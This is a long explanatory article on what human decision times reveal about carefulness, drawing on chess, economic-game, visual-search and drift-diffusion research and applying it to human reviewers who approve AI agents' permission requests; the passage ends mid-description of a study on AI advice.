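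These figures don't mean that thinking makes grandmasters play worse. Players spend longer on positions that are hard for people in ways a program's search doesn't capture, such as an unfamiliar arrangement of pieces, and this probably explains some of the remaining 1.6 points. Sunde and colleagues cite earlier research in which more time to deliberate improved chess players' performance. In their own data, among moves that took equally long, players with more time left on the clock chose slightly better. A player may benefit from every minute spent on a difficult position and still be less likely to find the best move than in an easy position that took ten seconds.

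Slower moves were also worse when Sunde and colleagues measured how much worse each move was than the best one. This addresses another possible objection, that counting only whether players found the best move is too strict. When two moves are almost equally good, a player who chooses the second counts as having missed the best move, although they have lost almost nothing.

The chess results are a useful upper limit on what a reader of approval logs can hope to learn from long decision times. The players are experts with strong incentives, they spend minutes on a decision, and they are almost certainly trying. If slow answers generally indicated better decisions in demanding work, they should have done so in chess.

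### When slower answers are better

In some demanding tasks, slower answers are better. Goldhammer and colleagues (2014) studied how time related to success in a large assessment of reading and problem solving. Longer times went with less success in routine reading, as in chess, but with more success in problem solving. This is the best evidence for the manager's intuition that a slow reviewer is a careful one, since checking what an agent is about to do can be a lot like solving a problem.

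*Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2024) cites an experiment by Achtziger and Alós-Ferrer in which quick choices were better in simple situations and worse in more complicated ones. Fudenberg and colleagues mention a similar pattern in short reasoning questions, where people who respond faster are less likely to be right. They suggest that impulsive people may find it more burdensome to spend time on a problem.

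Differences in caution can produce this result without any change to the drift-diffusion model. Suppose the careful reviewer (a = 4) and the hasty one (a = 2.5) each give half of the answers on the hard case. Correct answers then average 2.67 time units and errors 2.46, so slower answers are slightly better, because more of them come from the careful reviewer. If both reviewers also handle an equal number of easy cases, correct answers average 1.57 time units and errors 2.44, so slower answers are worse again. Whether slower answers are better or worse therefore depends on whether caution or case difficulty varies more among the answers.

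That may be part of why chess and problem-solving tests give opposite results. Grandmasters in a tournament all try hard, so most of the variation in their times comes from the positions. People taking a low-stakes test may differ greatly in how long they persist. A problem with several steps also takes a minimum amount of time, and someone who answers sooner has skipped something. Routine reading has fewer steps to skip, and a long time is more likely to mean that the person is struggling.

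Gonçalves adds that fast answers can also be bad because people may give up. In this model, a person knows how complex the problem is and weighs the benefit of a better answer against the time it takes. The table shows what this implies if a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth 0, each unit of time subtracts 0.05, and the person chooses the best threshold separation for each case (with s = 1).

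| Drift rate | Average decision time | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.62 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 87% |
| 0.25 | 1.43 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 52% |

The person takes longest over a moderately hard case. They spend the least time on the hardest case, because the evidence is so weak that collecting it isn't worth the effort, and their answer is little better than chance. A reviewer who approves a request within a few seconds may therefore have seen at once either that it was fine or that they would never understand it.

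Ability has a mixed effect on time for the same reason. In Gonçalves's model, more able people always choose better, but they are faster than others on simple problems and slower on very complex ones. In the table, someone whose drift rate on the hardest case was 0.25 instead of 0.1 would spend nearly six times as long on it. If a novice approves a request in ten seconds and an expert takes ten minutes over it, the reason may be that only the expert could make sense of it.

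It is uncertain how often people give up this way. The model assumes that they can recognise a hopeless case almost immediately. If they can't, they will treat it like any other case and be slow. In the dots task, people took longest when the motion was entirely random, and in the time-allocation experiments they lingered over near-ties until someone stopped them. People seem more likely to give up early when a case looks like hard work from the start, as a 400-line list of file changes does.

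Some permission requests need only routine reading, while others require problem solving. A reviewer who takes a minute to approve listing the files in a folder is probably confused or doing something else. Before approving a change to a production database's access rules, a reviewer has to work out who has access now, who would have it afterwards, and whether anything depends on the old rules. Here again, an approval after five seconds is more informative than one after ten minutes, because the reviewer could have spent the ten minutes either checking all of this or rereading an unclear summary.

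## Whether slow answers come from a separate reflective mode

In the drift-diffusion model, careful and hasty people decide by the same process and differ only in its settings. Dual-process theories suggest that answers can also be slow because reflection takes extra time to check or replace an intuitive answer. If that is usually why people are slow, a 40-second approval is better evidence of reflection than the drift-diffusion model implies.

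Researchers have argued about this mostly through experiments on generosity, where they can make a choice easier or harder just by changing the payoffs.

### Fast generosity and its replication

In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) ran ten studies with economic games and found that people who decided faster were more cooperative. In one of the games, a public-goods game, four strangers each receive some money and choose how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenters double and split equally. A player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar they put in, but the group gains overall. Rand and colleagues concluded that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them more selfish.

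The fast and slow deciders were different people, so the correlation alone could not show that reflection changed anyone's mind. Rand and colleagues therefore also controlled decision time. In one experiment, they told some students to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least 10 seconds. Among the students who obeyed, those told to decide quickly contributed about 15 percentage points more.

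*Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) describes a repeat of this experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 participants, with Rand advising on the procedure. Among only the participants who obeyed the time instructions, the difference was again large, at 10.4 percentage points. When everyone was counted, it almost disappeared, with the hurried group contributing 0.4 points less.

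The two results differ because 65.9% of the hurried group missed the deadline, while only 7.5% of the other group answered too early. Suppose that a third of people are naturally quick and contribute 60% of their money, that the rest are slower and contribute 48%, and that the deadline doesn't change what anyone gives. The group that has to wait will then contribute 52% on average. If the researchers drop everyone who missed the deadline from the hurried group, only the quick people remain, and they contribute 60%. Time pressure will then appear to raise contributions by eight points, even though it had no effect.

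Counting everyone avoids this bias, but it tests time pressure only weakly, because two thirds of the hurried group didn't hurry. Bouwmeester and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also cite a meta-analysis by Rand of 51 studies, which found that encouraging intuition increased cooperation in games like this one, though the results varied a great deal between studies. The replication is therefore good evidence against the original experiment, but it doesn't settle whether people are intuitively generous.

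### How the choice of cases makes one answer faster

Krajbich and colleagues offered a simpler explanation for the link between speed and generosity. People decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option. If an experiment contains many choices where people strongly prefer to be selfish, and few where they strongly prefer to be generous, selfish choices will be faster on average, even if people make both kinds of choice in the same way.

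They first tested this with a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money and the other has no say. Twenty-five people each made 70 choices between two divisions, one better for themselves and the other better for the recipient. Selfish choices took 2,822 milliseconds and generous ones 3,100. By the usual reasoning that faster choices are more intuitive, selfishness would be the intuitive response, the opposite of what Rand and colleagues had concluded.

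But the participants had chosen selfishly 64% of the time, and the gap in decision time was widest for the most selfish people and close to zero for people who chose each option about half the time. Krajbich and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much that person cared about the recipient's payoff, and from that, how strongly they preferred the option they chose in each case. Once the researchers adjusted for this strength of preference, generous choices were no slower than selfish ones.

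In the second test, 41 people each made 216 choices between $25 immediately and a larger sum later. The offers were well balanced, and participants took the immediate money 53% of the time. Immediate choices took 1,169 milliseconds and delayed ones 1,229, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Krajbich and colleagues then deliberately unbalanced the data by keeping only 140 of the 216 choices, selected so that the immediate money would usually be attractive. Participants took it in 68% of these. Choosing the immediate money now took 1,152 milliseconds and choosing the delayed money took 1,257, a statistically significant difference that disappeared again when the researchers adjusted for strength of preference. The participants and their answers had not changed, so the selection of choices alone had made patient decisions look slower and more reflective.

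In the third test, 175 students played the public-goods game in three versions. For each unit a player contributed, every member of the group received 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units. If generosity were simply the fast response, students who decided faster should have given more in all three versions.

| Return to each member | Average contribution | Quicker half gave | Slower half gave | Correlation of time and giving |
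| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% | −0.15 |

Quicker people gave less when giving was expensive and more when it was cheap. This reversal is hard to reconcile with a fixed generous impulse. The middle version, which used the original return, is weak evidence for either side because its correlation could easily be due to chance.

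The same thing can happen in an approval log. Suppose a careful reviewer, with a threshold separation of 4, handles 80 clearly safe requests (v = 2), 5 clearly dangerous ones (v = −2) and 15 with evenly balanced evidence (v = 0). The clear requests take 1.00 time units on average and the balanced ones 4.00, and the reviewer approves about half of the balanced ones. Approvals then average 1.26 time units and rejections 2.80. The reviewer decides every request in the same way, and rejections are slower only because most of them are balanced requests. A manager who looked only at the averages might wrongly conclude that the reviewer approves on instinct and rejects after reflection. If most requests were clearly dangerous, approvals would be slower than rejections.

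Krajbich and colleagues don't claim to have shown that intuition plays no part in generosity. Their first two tests, with 25 and 41 people, could have missed a small difference between the types of choice. They also say their results don't address experiments that impose time pressure.

### Conflict and time pressure

Rand soon co-wrote a paper, *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective* (Evans, Dillon and Rand, 2015), that rejected response time as a direct measure of intuition. The team found that very selfish and very cooperative decisions were both fast, while decisions in between were slow. This inverted U helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. Slower people will tend to be more generous in a sample where most give half or less, and less generous where most give half or more.

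Evans and colleagues attribute the slow decisions to conflict between self-interest and the wish to cooperate. When they increased that conflict, people took longer and gave more intermediate amounts. In two further studies, encouraging people to rely on intuition made them cooperate more, but they felt no less conflicted and their decisions were no more extreme. On this evidence, intuition may well affect what people choose, but a long response time is a sign of conflict, not reflection.

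Conflict also makes time-pressure experiments harder to interpret, as Merkel and Lohse (2016) point out in *Is fairness intuitive?* Suppose 50 people strongly prefer the fair option and 50 slightly prefer the selfish one. Under a tight deadline, the first 50 still choose fairly, but 20 of the others run out of time and pick at random, so 10 of them choose the fair option by mistake. Fair choices rise from 50% to 60%, although nobody had a fair intuition.

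An increase in fair choices under time pressure is clear evidence of a fair intuition only when fairness is the harder choice. If fairness is the easier choice and time pressure still doesn't increase it, that is evidence against a fair intuition. Other combinations of difficulty and result are ambiguous because the effects of intuition and mistakes could add up or cancel out.

Merkel and Lohse tested this with 134 students, who played four dictator games and four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game in which each player does better by not cooperating. Students under time pressure lost their €3 attendance fee if they missed the deadline in the decision that counted for payment. Only 0.5% of decisions came in late, so this experiment largely avoided the problem that weakened the 21-laboratory replication. Time pressure did not significantly increase fair choices in any of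 the eight games. In the prisoner's dilemmas, 46% cooperated under pressure and 48% after a delay. In the dictator games, 43% chose the equal split under pressure and 50% after a delay. But only 72 of the students faced a time limit or a delay, and Merkel and Lohse had planned for an effect of up to 30%, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

One of Merkel and Lohse's results doesn't fit the idea that the less popular choice is always slower. In the least rewarding prisoner's dilemma that students played without time constraints, only 34% cooperated, yet the cooperators were faster. Merkel and Lohse infer that the cooperators had stronger preferences than the others. That's possible, but they inferred this from the response times, so those times can't also test the explanation. Krajbich and colleagues avoided this circularity in their first two tests by estimating preferences from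 choices.

Time pressure also poses a problem for the simplest single-process account. In *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, Chen and Krajbich (2018) found that time pressure made generous people more generous and selfish people more selfish. They gave 102 people 200 dictator games each, some with a 2-second limit, some with a forced 10-second wait and some with no time constraint. In one game, participants could take 95 and give the other person 18, or take 85 and give 21. The simplest account predicts that people under pressure settle for less evidence, which should make their choices more random and so closer to a 50/50 split.

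Chen and Krajbich attribute this to the starting point. For a person who leans towards generosity, with a drift rate of 0.25 towards the generous option, narrowing the separation between the thresholds from 4 to 2 reduces generous choices from 73% to 62% if the evidence total starts midway between them. If it starts 0.75 closer to the generous threshold, the same change increases generous choices from 86% to 92%, because 0.75 is then a larger share of the distance from the midpoint to the threshold. A single process can therefore produce what looks like a shift to intuition.

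They checked this by fitting the model only to choices people made without time constraints. On a scale from 0 (the generous threshold) to 1 (the selfish one), the fitted starting point was 0.40 for people who were more generous under pressure than after a delay, and 0.55 for those who were more selfish under pressure. Even under the 2-second limit, people were faster when they had a stronger preference. If pressure had switched them to an automatic response that ignores the details of the choice, that relationship should have disappeared or become much weaker.

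When people had to wait 10 seconds before answering, the link between time and preference was weak. Chen and Krajbich suspect that most people had made up their minds well before the 10 seconds were over and then just waited to answer. A compulsory delay before approval could have the same result.

### The reply from dual-process theory

Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), in *Commentary*, accept that researchers should not call a response intuitive because it was fast, or reflective because it was slow. They say that dual-process theorists already call this mistake the labelling fallacy, and that many had warned against it. They object that Krajbich and colleagues attacked one kind of dual-process theory and left readers to think that response times could not support any other kind.

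Pennycook and colleagues prefer theories in which conflict between two initial answers causes deliberation. Suppose you learn that a group consists almost entirely of nurses, and then read a description of one member, Paul, who sounds much more like a doctor. In an experiment by De Neys and Glumicic, most people followed the stereotype in such cases, but they took about five seconds longer than when the stereotype and the numbers agreed. People who followed the numbers were slower too. Pennycook and colleagues take this to mean that people noticed the conflict and began to deliberate, even if they ended up with the stereotypical answer.

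They acknowledge that a single process would also be slower when the evidence conflicts, so they point to a more specific pattern. When the group was less lopsided, say 700 lawyers and 300 engineers instead of 995 and 5, conflict slowed stereotypical answers less, but the time people took to give the answer that the numbers supported did not change. They argue that people who gave the latter answer had to suppress the same stereotype in both cases, which took equally long. Among those who gave the stereotypical answer, more people failed to notice the conflict when the numbers were moderate, and so they answered quickly.

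This is better evidence for two processes than a simple difference in speed. In the basic drift-diffusion model, both answers to a given case take equally long on average, so weakening the evidence should change the times for both. But a single process can produce different times for the two answers if people have different starting points or pay different amounts of attention to the numbers. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to fit both kinds of model to the full distributions of times and see which predicts new data better.

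Some researchers have combined the two approaches. In the hybrid that Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Hügelschäfer (2016) use in *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, a person first detects and resolves any conflict, and then either an intuitive or a deliberative process produces the answer. The average response time is

D + pI + (1 − p)R,

where D is the time spent on the conflict, p is the probability that the intuitive process produces the answer, and I and R are the times the intuitive and deliberative processes take.

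Removing the conflict between an intuitive answer and the correct one can make people either faster or slower. Suppose that an intuitive answer takes 10 seconds, a deliberate one takes 30, and resolving a conflict adds 2. When there is a conflict and half of the people answer intuitively, the average is 22 seconds. If the intuitive answer is also the correct one, there is no conflict and perhaps 80% rely on intuition, so the average falls to 14 seconds. If the question has no intuitive answer, there is again no conflict, but everyone has to work the answer out, so the average rises to 30 seconds.

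Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested these predictions on 158 students. They used questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which tempt people to give an obvious but wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. The researchers also wrote matching versions in which the tempting answer was right or no answer was tempting. Response times on these questions matched the hybrid's predictions. Results were mixed for another set of questions, about common errors in judging probability, which people took longer to answer.

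Even these results don't clearly require two processes. A tempting cue is strong evidence even when it is misleading, so removing it should slow down a single accumulator as well. Similarly, reviewers may take longer over an agent's request with no description than over one with a misleading description, since they have only the command to rely on.

If a hybrid produces some answers with a fast process and others with a much slower one, response times should form two clusters. Chen and Krajbich report that one earlier model of intuition predicts this pattern, and that their data did not fit the prediction. The absence of two clusters is only weak evidence against hybrids in general, because two processes with similar or highly variable times would produce a single cluster.

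De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, keeps the distinction between intuition and deliberation but rejects two assumptions that often come with it. The first is that intuition cannot produce certain answers, such as the logical or the selfish one. De Neys reviewed the evidence on reasoning, morality and cooperation and found no solid support for this. The second concerns how people switch from intuition to deliberation. If only deliberation could produce the right answer, it is hard to see why anyone would start deliberating, since nothing would suggest that their first answer might be wrong.

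If De Neys is right, one engineer may know intuitively that a command is dangerous, while another may deliberate for a minute and approve it. An observer would then be unable to tell from the answer or the time taken which kind of thinking produced the decision.

### What instructions to deliberate change

Experimenters can ask people to deliberate instead of inferring deliberation from response times. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) gave 128 people 60 choices between two stocks. For each choice, four experts predicted whether each stock would do well or badly, and participants saw how often each expert had been right before. The researchers told 67 participants to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other 61 to make a conscious, reflective decision and take their time.

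People instructed to deliberate took an average of 9.2 seconds to respond, compared with 5.6 seconds in the intuitive group, and described their decisions as more conscious. They chose the stock that probability theory favoured 91% of the time, compared with 87% in the intuitive group. Asking people to reflect improved their choices, but added about 90 seconds of total response time for each additional good choice.

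Forst and Glöckner then asked whether the two groups had decided in different ways. They compared several models of how people might combine the predictions, including following the best expert, counting the favourable predictions, and adding them up with more weight for better experts. The most successful model was a network representing the experts and the stocks. Each favourable prediction strengthens a stock, the two stocks suppress each other, and as a stock gains strength, the experts who favour it gain weight. The network keeps adjusting until it settles on one stock, which takes longer when the experts are divided.

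The network best accounted for choices, times and confidence in 59% of participants, and the mix of strategies did not differ significantly between the groups. In both groups, people were faster when one stock was clearly better. The network predicted response times somewhat more accurately in the deliberate group, but one would expect the opposite if deliberation had replaced an automatic process with step-by-step calculation. Such a calculation should have taken about the same time on every problem, since each had four experts.

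The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that both groups used the same process. The weighted sum was the best model for 33% of the deliberate group and 24% of the intuitive group. A dual-process theorist would predict a difference in this direction, and a study of this size could miss a modest shift. Forst and Glöckner warn that a model they didn't test might fit equally well, and they did not test the drift-diffusion model or any other accumulation model. In such a model, higher thresholds would explain why the deliberate group was slower and more accurate, but the group should then also have been more confident, and it wasn't.

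In *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, Glöckner and Jekel (2026) analysed 250 choices of the same kind from each of 249 participants, who had also taken a seven-question version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. People with higher scores chose better (a correlation of 0.32), but they were neither slower (−0.03) nor more confident (0.03). The network model fitted the choices of less reflective people well and those of more reflective people even better.

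People who scored higher on the test made better choices without taking more time. This may not be because they were more reflective, since the test also measures ability. Its scores correlated at 0.62 with intelligence, and when Glöckner and Jekel controlled for intelligence, the link between test scores and good choices shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

Glöckner and Jekel argue that their results count against explaining reflection by higher thresholds, since higher thresholds should make people slower. That is true if nothing else differs, but a more reflective person may also have a higher drift rate. Suppose one person has a drift rate of 0.5 and a threshold separation of 3, and a more reflective and able person has 0.8 and 3.5. The first is right in 82% of decisions and takes 1.91 time units on average, while the second is right in 94% and takes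 1.94. An accumulation model can therefore account for the response times, though it has more trouble explaining why confidence did not differ.

The same data also partly support judging people by their response times. Participants who were slower on average chose better, with a correlation of 0.40, even after Glöckner and Jekel controlled for reflection scores and intelligence. All participants worked on the same kind of problem, with all the information in front of them, and earned money for good choices. Under those conditions, a person's average time over 250 choices probably partly reflects how carefully they work. However, the correlation compares people, so it doesn't show that any one person's slower answers were better than their faster ones.

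### How far a single process goes

A single process can explain why one type of choice is faster than another, why people slow down when the options are closely matched, and why time pressure can exaggerate their existing tendencies, so a separate reflective mode adds little to the explanation of these findings. The case for a separate mode is stronger when people have to suppress a tempting answer, as in the problems with nurses and doctors, although a sufficiently flexible single process might explain those results too.

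The experiments are much weaker evidence about the kind of review where reflection matters most. In the stock task, participants could see everything they needed at once and only had to combine it. A reviewer working out who will lose access to a database has to think of the question, look for the answer and remember it while checking something else. Evans and Stanovich define deliberate thinking by this use of working memory and hypothetical reasoning. Forst and Glöckner accept that tasks with several steps may involve different processes.

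Researchers who favour a single process also disagree about what it is. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence keeps its value while the person adds it up. In the network model, people come to trust evidence more if it supports the option they are already leaning towards. This matters for oversight because a reviewer inclined to approve might spend extra time explaining away a warning. Part of the dispute is about words, since some would call Forst and Glöckner's theory a dual-process theory because it has an automatic process that always runs and a deliberate one that monitors it and corrects its inputs.

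Resolving this dispute would not help a manager much in interpreting a log of decision times. In Forst and Glöckner's study, two groups faced the same 60 problems, and one group had explicit instructions to reflect. The groups' average times overlapped so much that someone who knew only a participant's average over all 60 choices could guess their group correctly only about two times in three.

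## Caution and expectation: how much evidence a person requires before approving

Of the things that can lengthen a decision, caution is closest to what the manager means by scrutiny. A reviewer who needs strong evidence before approving usually has to examine the request for longer. In the drift-diffusion model, the evidence needed for an approval is the distance from the starting point to the approve threshold, a − z. That distance is shorter if the reviewer is less cautious, which brings the thresholds closer together, or expects the request to be fine, which moves the starting point towards "approve".

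Approval times alone don't distinguish these two causes well. Suppose one reviewer has a threshold separation of 2 and starts in the middle, at 1, while another has a separation of 4 and starts at 3, so each needs 1 unit of evidence to approve. The table shows how they would handle harmless requests with a drift rate of 1 and harmful ones with a drift rate of −1 (s = 1).

| | Low caution (a = 2, z = 1) | Strong expectation (a = 4, z = 3) |
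| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless requests approved | 88% | 99.8% |
| Harmful requests approved | 12% | 14% |
| Average time on harmless requests | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Average time on harmful requests | 0.76 | 2.46 |

Both reviewers are quick with harmless requests and approve a similar share of harmful ones, but their rejections differ much more. The less cautious reviewer rejects as quickly as they approve, and turns down 12% of harmless requests. The other almost never rejects a harmless request, but takes about two and a half times as long over a harmful one. Telling the first reviewer to be more careful might help. The second is already careful in that sense, and may need a reason to expect more harmful requests.

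### Asking people to be accurate

Caution lengthens decisions. In the second dots experiment by Ratcliff and McKoon, 14 students were told before each block of 96 displays to answer either as quickly or as accurately as possible. Instructions to be accurate slowed the quickest tenth of answers by 40 to 100 milliseconds and the slowest tenth by 250 to 550. They raised accuracy by 0 to 6 percentage points, depending on the difficulty of the display. Giving up speed for accuracy in this way is called the speed–accuracy trade-off. The extra time is not always worthwhile, and it was not in the stock-picking study, where instructions to deliberate slowed people down.

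Extra caution adds more time and prevents fewer errors when the evidence is weak. With the fitted values from this experiment, the simple formulas predict that the extra caution would nearly double the decision time on the hardest displays, from 0.29 to 0.57 seconds, but reduce errors only from 42% to 38%. On the easiest displays, it would add about an eighth of a second and reduce errors from 10% to 4%. A reviewer who tries to be more careful will therefore gain the least accuracy on the requests that take longest.

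Accuracy instructions can change error rates without changing average response times, as they did in *Instructed speed and accuracy affect binding*, a study of how people link successive responses. They can also affect more than caution. *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning* found that accuracy instructions also raised drift rate and non-decision time, though only early in training.

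People also become more cautious on hard tasks without being told to. *Sequential sampling models with variable boundaries and non-normal noise* found a wider threshold separation in a complex task than in a simple one, meaning that people required more evidence before deciding, apparently to compensate for slower evidence. A long decision time on a difficult request may therefore reflect both weak evidence and extra caution.

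### What a 99% expectation does to the evidence required

The sequential probability ratio test shows how much an expectation should shorten an ideal reviewer's decision. It is the procedure behind Wald's proof: a person adds up the evidence for one hypothesis over another and stops at a chosen level of certainty. Here the hypotheses are that a request is harmless and that it is harmful. If the pieces of evidence are independent, Bayes' theorem gives

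log posterior odds = log prior odds + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + …

The odds are the probability that the request is harmless divided by the probability that it is harmful. Each likelihood ratio (LR) is the probability of that piece of evidence if the request is harmless, divided by its probability if the request is harmful. The starting point is the prior log odds, and the threshold is the log odds at which the reviewer is certain enough to approve.

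If 99% of requests are harmless, the prior odds that a request is harmless are 99 to 1, and their natural logarithm is 4.6. A reviewer who requires 99% certainty can therefore approve at once, without further evidence. A reviewer who requires 99.9% certainty needs odds of 999 to 1, whose logarithm is 6.9. To make up the difference of 2.3, they need evidence about ten times as likely to appear with a harmless request as with a harmful one. With even prior odds, the same reviewer would need to make up the full 6.9, which takes evidence about a thousand times as likely.

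| Share of requests expected to be harmless | Evidence needed for 99% certainty | Evidence needed for 99.9% certainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 90% | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 99% | 0 | 2.3 |
| 99.9% | 0 | 0 |

A reviewer who comes to expect harmless requests can decide much faster without lowering their standard of certainty. Suppose a reviewer wants to be 99.9% certain before approving or rejecting a request, and gains an average of 2 units of evidence per unit of time. Harmless requests will take an average of 3.4 time units if the reviewer starts from even odds, and 1.2 if they start out 99% sure that the request is harmless. A manager who saw times fall by two thirds might suspect that the reviewer had become less careful.

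A reviewer can require high certainty and still approve a large share of the harmful requests. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, a reviewer who requires 99.9% certainty approves about 9,910 requests, including about 10 of the harmful ones. If the same reviewer had initially expected half the requests to be harmful, only about one harmful request in a thousand would get through. A reviewer who requires only 99% certainty approves every request, including all 100 harmful ones, and is still right 99% of the time.

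Decision times would not help the manager find those 10 mistakes. If harmful requests are as clear as harmless ones, mistaken and correct approvals both take 1.2 time units on average. Rejecting a harmful request takes about 5.5 time units because the evidence must first overcome the reviewer's expectation.

People adjust in this direction, but not by exactly this amount. When Ratcliff and McKoon's students expected 75% of the displays to go one way, the prior log odds were 1.1, so the test prescribes a shift of 1.1. The fitted starting points moved by the equivalent of only about 0.8 on the easiest displays and 0.2 on the hardest. However, the test isn't strictly the best procedure when easy and hard cases are mixed.

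Expectation could also change how people weigh the evidence, so that everything they see counts a little more towards the likelier answer. That would mostly affect slow answers, whereas a shift in the starting point also affects fast ones. In the dots experiment, the timing of the fastest answers changed by up to 100 milliseconds, and Ratcliff and McKoon attributed most of the effect to the starting point. Criss (2010) reached the same conclusion for recognition memory after varying the share of test items that people had studied. *A diffusion model account of criterion shifts in the lexical decision task* (2008) reports that when people judge whether strings of letters are words, they are likewise slower and less accurate on words when words are less common, and on non-words when non-words are.

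### When a fast approval is reasonable

Ignoring an unlikely danger is often sensible. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* gives the example of looking for lions, which is worthwhile on the Serengeti but not in Minneapolis. Bombs in luggage and cancers in screening are also rare, but missing one is far worse than failing to spot a lion in the distance.

How sure a reviewer should be before approving a request depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose that refusing a harmless request wastes 10 minutes, because the engineer then has to do the job by hand, and that approving a harmful one leads to 8 hours of repairs. The second mistake wastes 48 times as much time, so a reviewer who had to decide immediately should approve if the odds that the request is harmless are better than 48 to 1, which is a probability of about 98%. At 99%, approving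 the request unread would waste 4.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.9 for refusing it unread.

The reviewer can also check a request before deciding. If a one-minute check would reliably reveal the harmful requests, it takes less time than approving unread, which leads to an average of 4.8 minutes of repair time. A reviewer can therefore be certain enough to prefer approving to refusing, but not certain enough to skip the check. If the damage would take only half an hour to repair, approving unread would lead to an average of 0.3 minutes of repair time, so the check would waste time.

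The 99% also has to apply to the request at hand. Suppose that one in 10,000 requests to list files is harmful, and one in 20 requests to delete them. A reviewer who wants 99.9% certainty needs no further evidence for the listing, but needs 4.0 units for the deletion. If the same reviewer treats every request as 99% safe because that is the overall rate, they will demand 2.3 units for both, wasting effort on listings and approving deletions on too little evidence.

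### Searching for things that are rarely there

Airport and cancer screening have led psychologists to study how people search for things that are almost never present. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked non-experts to search cluttered images for tools. Participants missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

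People also give up sooner when targets are rare. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that the time people took to answer "absent" rose and fell with how common targets were, while their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change. They concluded that rarity affects both how much evidence people need before they call an object a target and how long they search before they quit.

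The quitting threshold is especially relevant to approvals. A reviewer who reads a long list of file changes and finds nothing wrong is much like a searcher who answers "absent". Both base their answer on everything they looked at and on the assumption that the rest is fine.

Eye movements show that quicker "absent" answers can mean less searching. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* describes experiments in which a target appeared partway through the search, to control how soon people found it. When people were used to finding targets early, they answered "absent" about 25% sooner than in a control experiment. They also inspected fewer items than people who were used to finding targets later. This is good evidence for the manager's intuition that someone who approves quickly may not have looked at everything. It also suggests that a reviewer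 who has seen only obvious problems may stop reading too early to find a subtle one.

Experts are affected too. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports a study in which radiologists read 100 mammogram cases, 50 with cancer. They read the cases once as a batch and once mixed into many months of their normal work, where only a few in every thousand women screened have cancer. In normal work they missed about 30% of the cancers, more than twice the rate in the batch, and raised somewhat fewer false alarms. Researchers found similar effects among newly trained airport screeners and specialists who read cervical cancer tests.

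*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to distinguish targets did not reliably change. The direction of the shift is hard to doubt, but its true size may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

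The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that no target was there, which strengthens the expectation of finding nothing. Reviewers of agent actions seldom learn whether each decision was right, so the laboratory results may overstate the problem for them. However, a reviewer who approves a hundred requests and sees nothing break also gets a kind of feedback, which is misleading if the damage takes months to appear. The same shift may contribute to falling scrutiny in code review.

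*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues that people miss rare targets mainly because they disengage more often when targets are rare, rather than because of expectation. If so, longer approvals would be less reassuring, since a reviewer whose mind is wandering may also be slow. Some misses are also slips of the hand, which people can correct if they can change their last answer.

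The evidence is also mixed on whether people are slower to report rare targets when they find them. They should be slower if low prevalence moves the starting point away from "target", as *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes. Wolfe and Van Wert saw no such slowing, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports slower responses to rarer targets when people searched for several targets at once.

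The most extreme figures come from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The overall rate of harmful requests may therefore be a poor guide to what reviewers will miss. Reviewers who see something suspicious every day may still overlook a kind of attack that they meet once a year.

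Brief practice with frequent targets and full feedback made people less likely to miss rare targets afterwards. Most of the other remedies Wolfe's group tried did not work. In the experiments on searching for several targets, rewarding people for finding rare targets also helped, which suggests that people search better when more depends on it.

### Higher stakes, longer decisions and wrong advice

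However, higher stakes can make people slower without making them better. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) studied 52 people recruited online who diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of virtual creatures made of blocks. A creature was ill if it had at least two symptoms from a list. Participants judged 40 pictures alone, then judged them again in a different order with advice from an AI, which was right for 28 pictures and wrong for 12.

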